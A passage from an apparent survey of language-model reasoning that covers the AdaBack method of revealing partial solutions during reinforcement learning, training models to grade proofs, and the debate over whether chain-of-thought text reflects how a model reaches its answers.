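In 2022, this was a way to get formal proofs from models that could rarely write one unaided. The strongest systems of late 2026 find long proofs themselves. The earlier failures to find or follow arguments were limits of particular models and don't show a lasting limit on language models in general.

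### Training with partly revealed solutions

Training can also separate finding an argument from following one. If a model practises finishing partly revealed solutions and later solves new problems without being shown any of the solution, its earlier failures probably came from the difficulty of searching for a whole solution at once.

*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) explains why this might work. In reinforcement learning, a model tries problems and learns from the attempts that earn a reward. On a long problem, the model has a tiny chance of getting every step right, so it almost never earns a reward. If the researcher reveals every step except the last, the model only has to get that one right. Once it has learned that step, the researcher can hide the last two, and so on.

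The AdaBack method adjusts how much of the solution it reveals to the model for each problem. If the model's average reward on a problem falls below a threshold, AdaBack reveals more of the solution next time. Otherwise, it reveals less.

They first tested it on an artificial task. The input is a row of 16 bits, each 0 or 1. For each input bit *x*ᵢ, the model writes a bit *y*ᵢ of its choice and then a check bit

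*z*ᵢ = *z*ᵢ₋₁ ⊕ *x*ᵢ ⊕ *y*ᵢ,

which is 1 if the three bits on the right include an odd number of ones (*z*₀ is 0). Guessing gets all 16 check bits right once in 65,536 attempts. A Llama model with one billion parameters first trained on 1,024 worked examples. Ordinary reinforcement learning then earned it only the small reward for the correct format. With AdaBack, it learned the task in under 700 training iterations.

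On this task, search was clearly the obstacle to learning. But the model had not learned the rule for the check bits from the worked examples, so the revealed solutions also gave it a chance to learn the steps themselves. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model could already do each step and only needed to find the right sequence.

The gains on mathematics problems were smaller. Both methods in the table started from models already trained on full written solutions, so the difference between them comes from revealing parts of those solutions during reinforcement learning. MATH and DeepScaleR are harder than GSM8K.

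| Test set | Llama 1B, ordinary | Llama 1B, AdaBack | Llama 3B, ordinary | Llama 3B, AdaBack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 36.7% | 43.2% | 72.7% | 70.7% |
| GSM8K with numbers in base 7 | 14.4% | 24.5% | 45.4% | 49.9% |
| GSM8K, two problems joined | 6.9% | 11.3% | 42.7% | 42.2% |
| MATH | 7.4% | 9.5% | 17.7% | 19.9% |
| DeepScaleR | 7.1% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 12.5% |

The largest gain was for the smaller model on base-7 arithmetic, an unfamiliar format that made rewards rare at first. On MATH and DeepScaleR, both models still failed at least 80% of the problems, so rare rewards during training explain at most part of their failures. AdaBack gave no benefit when a model could already solve nearly all the training problems.

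Amani and colleagues argue that AdaBack teaches models solutions they could not reach before, because it also raised the share of GSM8K problems that a model solved at least once in many attempts. Bachmann and colleagues found that lucky guesses inflated this measure considerably for two small Qwen2.5 models on competition problems, so the gains in ordinary accuracy are better evidence.

Researchers can also train models to check arguments. Dekoninck and colleagues rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model for agreeing with the experts' verdicts, and its accuracy on new proofs rose from 70.7% to 83.8%. Seeing a correct solution raised the model's score by 4.7 points before training but no longer helped afterward. The model had apparently learned to check proofs without one, although training improved its accuracy less on proofs from other sources.

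In 2026, Ospanov and colleagues got a different result when they trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on graded faulty proofs. The model's agreement with the correct grades rose from 0.02 to 0.35 when it had the reference solution and marking scheme, but only from 0.06 to 0.07 without them. Practice with supplied solutions therefore need not carry over to working without them. The two studies differ in models, data and training method, so it is unclear which difference led to the different results.

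### What is the intermediate text?

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reject the description this section has used so far, of a chain of thought as an argument that a model can find, follow or check. They urge researchers to stop calling the text a model writes before its answer "reasoning" or "thinking", because its resemblance to human working may have little to do with how the model gets its answer.

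Kambhampati and colleagues' main evidence comes from small models they trained to find paths through mazes. Each training example included a maze, a trace of the steps a standard search algorithm took, and the resulting path. Because the algorithm has exact rules, the researchers could check every trace the models wrote. Whether a trace was valid was only loosely related to whether the path was correct. When the researchers gave each training maze the trace from a different maze but kept the correct path, the models did as well or better. Accuracy fell only when the training data mixed correct and swapped traces. The researchers suggest that a consistent pattern in the training data matters more than what the traces mean.

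They propose that intermediate text works as an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely. In symbols, a text *t* is useful for a question *q* if

P(correct | *q*, *t*) > P(correct | *q*),

and nothing in this condition requires *t* to be a valid argument or even readable. A gold trace that raises the score meets the condition too, whether the model follows the argument or just picks out a number.

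The practical concern is that people will trust a model's intermediate text too much. In an experiment by the same group, people who saw this text, or a summary of it, were more likely to accept wrong answers. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) adds that relying on the text for safety monitoring seems unwise until there is better evidence that it corresponds to the model's internal computation.

Kambhampati and colleagues make a narrower claim than their rhetoric may suggest. They accept that intermediate text improves performance and that some passages may make sense as reasoning, but they object to relying on the appearance of reasoning when deciding whether to trust an answer.

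Bachmann and colleagues see more of a parallel with people. A person stuck on a hard problem can often finish it once given the key insight, provided the gap in ability isn't too large. The researchers interpret their transfer experiments the same way, and note that a model's difficulty tends to lie in a few steps, as it often does for people. The jumps they found at seemingly trivial steps fit the parallel less well.

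The two positions rest on different kinds of experiment. A model trained on swapped traces can learn to write them as a fixed format and find the path by other means, whereas a gold-trace experiment supplies text to a model that has already learned to use it. In Wang and Wei's experiments, replacing a rationale with a Wikipedia passage on a similar topic removed almost all of the gain, so the content of supplied text clearly affects how such models perform. The maze results are a good reason to doubt that a model's own trace records how it reached its answer, but they are weak evidence that the content of an argument has no effect on a model that is given it.

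Transfer between models is also weaker evidence of human-like reasoning than it seems. Language models learn from much of the same human writing, so a text that helps one is likely to help another, even if neither uses it the way a person would.
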